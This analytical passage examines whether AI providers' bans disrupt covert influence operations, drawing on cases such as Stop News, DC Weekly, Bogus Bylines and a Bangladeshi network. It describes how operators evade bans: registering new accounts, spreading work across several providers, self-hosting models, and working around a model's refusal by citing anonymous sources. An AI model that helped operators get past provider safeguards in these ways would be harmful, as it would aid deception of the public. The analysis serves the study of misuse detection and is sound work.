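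Anthropic may have stopped other operations earlier without writing about them, since an operation with no posts makes a thin case study. For the published cases, the reports give few dates. The table shows the earliest dated activity in each case and the date of the ban or its announcement:

| Operation | Earliest dated activity | Ban | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | Website registered, February 2025 | Announced August 2026 | 18 months |
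| Bogus Bylines | First known article, July 2025 | Announced October 2026 | 15 months |
| Fake local newsrooms | X accounts created from June 2025 | December 2025 to August 2026 | 6–14 months |
| Stop News, after its return | TikTok video, January 2025 | Announced October 2025 | 9 months |
| Dark Clark | Emails to schools, May 2026 | Announced October 2026 | 5 months |
| Trolling Stone | Facebook Pages registered, October 2025 | Announced February 2026 | 4 months |
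| Malaysian election platform | News site registered, May 2026 | By August 2026 | Up to 3 months |

These gaps don't measure how quickly the provider reacted. A ban can precede its announcement by weeks, and an operation can run for a long time before it uses a chatbot. The Burke Institute's articles didn't come from ChatGPT, so OpenAI might have banned the accounts soon after their first request, when the website was already more than a year old. Outsiders would need the dates of the first request, the first alarm and the ban to judge the provider's speed, and none of these cases includes all three.

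In the case of the fake French newsrooms, Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025. It is unclear whether Anthropic noticed the signs that day or found them later when reviewing past activity. If it noticed them that day, the agency kept its Claude account for at least another 11 weeks.

Anthropic also says it disrupted this network before it could build a real audience. By then the sites had published thousands of articles, so they may just have been bad at attracting readers. But Anthropic could still be right, because the agency wrote the articles to climb search rankings, which can take months. Comparing the sites with similar ones that nobody interrupted would help show which explanation is right.

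The campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, is a rough comparison. Its posts don't appear to have come from ChatGPT, so OpenAI's ban couldn't have cut off its supply of text. According to OpenAI, its tweets typically got no engagement, and its most viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. Social media companies were removing the campaign's accounts, which may have reduced its reach, but a campaign can clearly reach few people even when a model provider hasn't cut off its text.

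Other bans came too late to stop the operators from finding an audience. Bogus Bylines had placed almost 100 articles, and Dark Clark had provoked a reaction from a politician. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, calls these two the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI has reported. Whether they were the first depends on the threshold for "high-impact", since OpenAI had already put Trolling Stone and No Bell at the low end of Category Four.

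### The return of Stop News

Stop News is the best-documented test of what happens after a ban. Meta removed Facebook accounts linked to it in August 2024, and OpenAI reported banning its ChatGPT accounts that October. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, then examined the network and found that its websites had drawn few views and seemed to have been inactive since December, according to Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*.

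The operation continued. In January 2025, the operation's TikTok account showed an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia, and by October OpenAI had caught the operators using ChatGPT again. They were posting on websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets as before. Someone watching only the websites that winter could easily have concluded that the bans had worked.

The operators did change their methods. VIGINUM found that their use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. OpenAI saw the same decline in its own records. That alone might mean the operators were making images elsewhere, but VIGINUM's finding makes a real decline more likely. The bans may have made images harder to produce, the operators may have thought that images attracted investigators, or they may have preferred video.

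The operators needed several tools to make their new videos. They asked ChatGPT to write a script in Russian, and they split it into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each one, apparently to use with another company's model. They then had ChatGPT translate the script into French. One finished video had a caption with "ces" where the translation had correctly used "ses". The two words sound alike, so the caption was probably transcribed from the audio, and nobody with good French checked it. Using several tools therefore lowered the videos' quality somewhat, but hardly enough to stop the operators.

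OpenAI also lowered the operation's Breakout rating from Three to Two because it had overestimated the operation's success before the ban, not because the ban worked. The 2024 rating relied on apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add material to those sites without the administrators' knowledge.

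### New accounts and other providers

Many operators can easily replace a banned account. The Bangladeshi operator already had 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects more attempts. Closing accounts alone would delay this operator by little more than the time it takes to register again. Anthropic has also built detections for the operation's behavioural signature, which should make returning harder if the operator keeps the same script and instructions.

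Operators can also move to another provider. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI linked the actor behind "A2Z", an operation it had banned in 2024, to an operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The Kenyan operator also used both companies' models. Neither case shows that a ban caused the operator to move, because the operators may have been using both services all along.

Operators commonly use several models at once, so a ban from one may not matter much because they already have an account elsewhere. The No Bell user had ChatGPT write image prompts for Google's Gemini and edit a picture that Gemini had apparently made. The edited picture became the banner of a Facebook Page about Kenya. The Bangladeshi operator also had Claude write image prompts, presumably for another company's model, since Claude doesn't generate images.

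Nobody can calculate from these cases how often banned operators return, because providers know about only the returns they detect, and some of those are uncertain. For example, the shared images in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) may or may not mean that an operation reported eight months earlier had come back. An operator who disappears from the record may have given up, changed provider or become more careful.

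### What does an operation lose without AI?

The best evidence of what AI adds to a real operation comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as a Washington news outlet and adopted AI partway through. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the site in *Generative propaganda*. Until September 2023, it mostly copied articles from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, an American far-right site, and replaced their names with its own. On 20 September, it largely switched from copying articles to rewriting them. One article published that day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

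Wack and colleagues downloaded the site's posts before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, so the operators had no chance to tidy up first. They compared 22,889 articles from April to November:

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier earlier period | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average topic entropy of an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Average score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
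| Average score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared the new output mainly with the busier period before the slump to avoid exaggerating AI's effect. They couldn't rule out that something else changed in September, such as the budget or the number of staff.

The paper's evidence that AI broadened the site's coverage is weaker. It uses the average entropy of the site's articles, which rose by 55%, an increase the paper describes as "almost twice". An article's entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article that a statistical model assigns to topic i. It is zero for an article about one topic and rises as the article mixes in more. A site could therefore publish a thousand articles, each on a different topic, and still score zero. A better sign of breadth is that the site began to draw on Fox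 News and several Russian state outlets, whose stories the AI could translate or slant.

The researchers also tested persuasion by surveying 880 American adults, using 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Reading articles from either period made people more likely to agree with the author's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

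This doesn't show that AI writes propaganda as well as people do. The older articles were mostly stolen from other outlets, so the survey compared AI rewrites with other people's journalism and commentary. Twenty articles on one subject are also too few to rule out a modest difference. The model was also much weaker than current ones, which might make more of a difference.

If losing the model exactly reversed the gain from using it, DC Weekly's output would fall by 58%. But the operators could switch models or go back to copying articles, which persuaded readers just as well. The site's biggest successes were carefully invented stories, such as the claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated on social media. The AI-written articles mostly made the site look like a newspaper. A ban could remove more than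 half of them without affecting the yacht story.

Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* supports the finding about quantity. Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, concluded that AI had helped several well-known operations, including CopyCop and Spamouflage, produce more content faster, but that the quality remained low.

What a ban takes away therefore depends on what the operators used the model for:

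| Operation | Main use of the model | What the ban itself didn't remove |
|---|---|---|
| Central African radio | Scripts, posts, staff management | A radio station five years older than ChatGPT |
| Burke Institute | Promotional posts | The website and Telegram channels |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports | A research centre with local staff |
| Fake local newsrooms | Writing and rewriting articles | About 70 websites and more than 320 X accounts |
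| Pro-Awami League news | Headlines and fabricated stories | Videos already scheduled on YouTube |

The French agency and the Bangladeshi operator probably had the most to lose, because they used the model to make their main product. But the Bangladeshi operator's scheduled videos could have kept appearing for weeks after the ban unless YouTube removed them. The Russians behind Dark Clark mostly lost help with paperwork.

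### Takedowns and exposure

Social media companies can cut an operation off from its audience, which is harder to replace than a chatbot account. In "Fish Food", losing the X account with more than 600,000 followers would probably have hurt the campaign more than losing ChatGPT, since another model or a person could have written the tweets.

However, takedowns are uneven across platforms. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a reprint of a WIRED article, describes "Operation Overload", which spread fake material on several platforms. Researchers found that Bluesky had suspended 65% of the operation's fake accounts, while X had done very little. On TikTok, 13 accounts collected 3 million views before the company acted. Bluesky's suspension rate doesn't measure how much the operation's reach fell, because it doesn't account for any replacement accounts the operators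 created.

Account removals can also come after other sites have published the material. Meta took down 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages in the No Bell network, according to Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper. The operation's articles had already appeared on African news sites, and Microsoft's news portal MSN had republished some. OpenAI found references to earlier Pages about Zambia and Namibia that no longer existed, so the operators had probably continued after at least one previous round of removals.

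Spamouflage has survived public exposure as well as account bans. In 2023 Meta attributed the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the US Justice Department accused Chinese officers of running a campaign to silence dissidents abroad. OpenAI exposed one of the network's websites in 2024. In late 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement was still reporting on very similar attacks. Exposure doesn't seem to deter an operator whose government pays for the work and won't prosecute anyone for it.

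DC Weekly's operators adapted after the BBC exposed them. Within months, several sites posing as newspapers from other American cities were using the same methods. Wack and colleagues cite Recorded Future's research on CopyCop for the new sites' use of AI, so the network behind them seems to be CopyCop, which now very likely runs models on its own servers. It apparently switched from an OpenAI model, but we don't know whether the reason was a ban, refusals or cost.

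Exposure helps most when someone is ready to use the information. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, reports that Code for Africa, a data journalism group, independently examined the No Bell network that Meta and OpenAI had removed. But the American government has become a weaker partner. Axios reports that by August 2025 the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations.

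Publicity can even help the operators. Operation Overload emailed examples of its fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, presumably because a debunking also spreads the fake. Publicity probably did more damage to Dark Clark, because its unwitting Latin American employees could now learn whom they had been working for. If they quit, publicity would have deprived the operation of staff, which closing a ChatGPT account couldn't do.

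### Banning at once or watching for longer

Providers may learn more by leaving an account open. If OpenAI had closed the account after the first request from the user who wanted to discredit Takaichi, it would have missed the later status report and the hashtag that led investigators to the posts. OpenAI doesn't say it waited on purpose, and it may not have noticed the user at that point.

Waiting did little harm in that case because the operators used ChatGPT only to polish reports on propaganda made elsewhere. The same was mostly true of Dark Clark, whose reports to a superior revealed campaigns that, as Huo writes, nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

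The Bangladeshi operation was different because each run of the script gave the operator three more fabricated stories. After a few runs, investigators would have learned little from reading more. A short wait might still have been worthwhile to find all 29 accounts, since banning only the first would have warned the operator and left the other 28 working.

Leaving accounts open to gather intelligence is much harder to defend when the operators are targeting particular people. With the Iranian opposition network, for example, it would have meant helping the operators impersonate an activist to his contacts inside Iran, who could be in serious danger if their political conversations became known.

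A provider could try to limit the harm by refusing the worst requests while it investigates. This worked only partly in the Central African Republic, where Claude refused to name real people as militants and the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead. Providers can also coordinate with social media companies so that an operation loses its audience and its model access on the same day, which leaves the operators no time to save one after losing the other.

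In their reports on influence operations, OpenAI and Anthropic don't say how long they watched an operation before acting, so outsiders can't tell why Bogus Bylines kept publishing for 15 months. OpenAI may have been gathering evidence, it may not have noticed, or the operators may have only recently started using ChatGPT.
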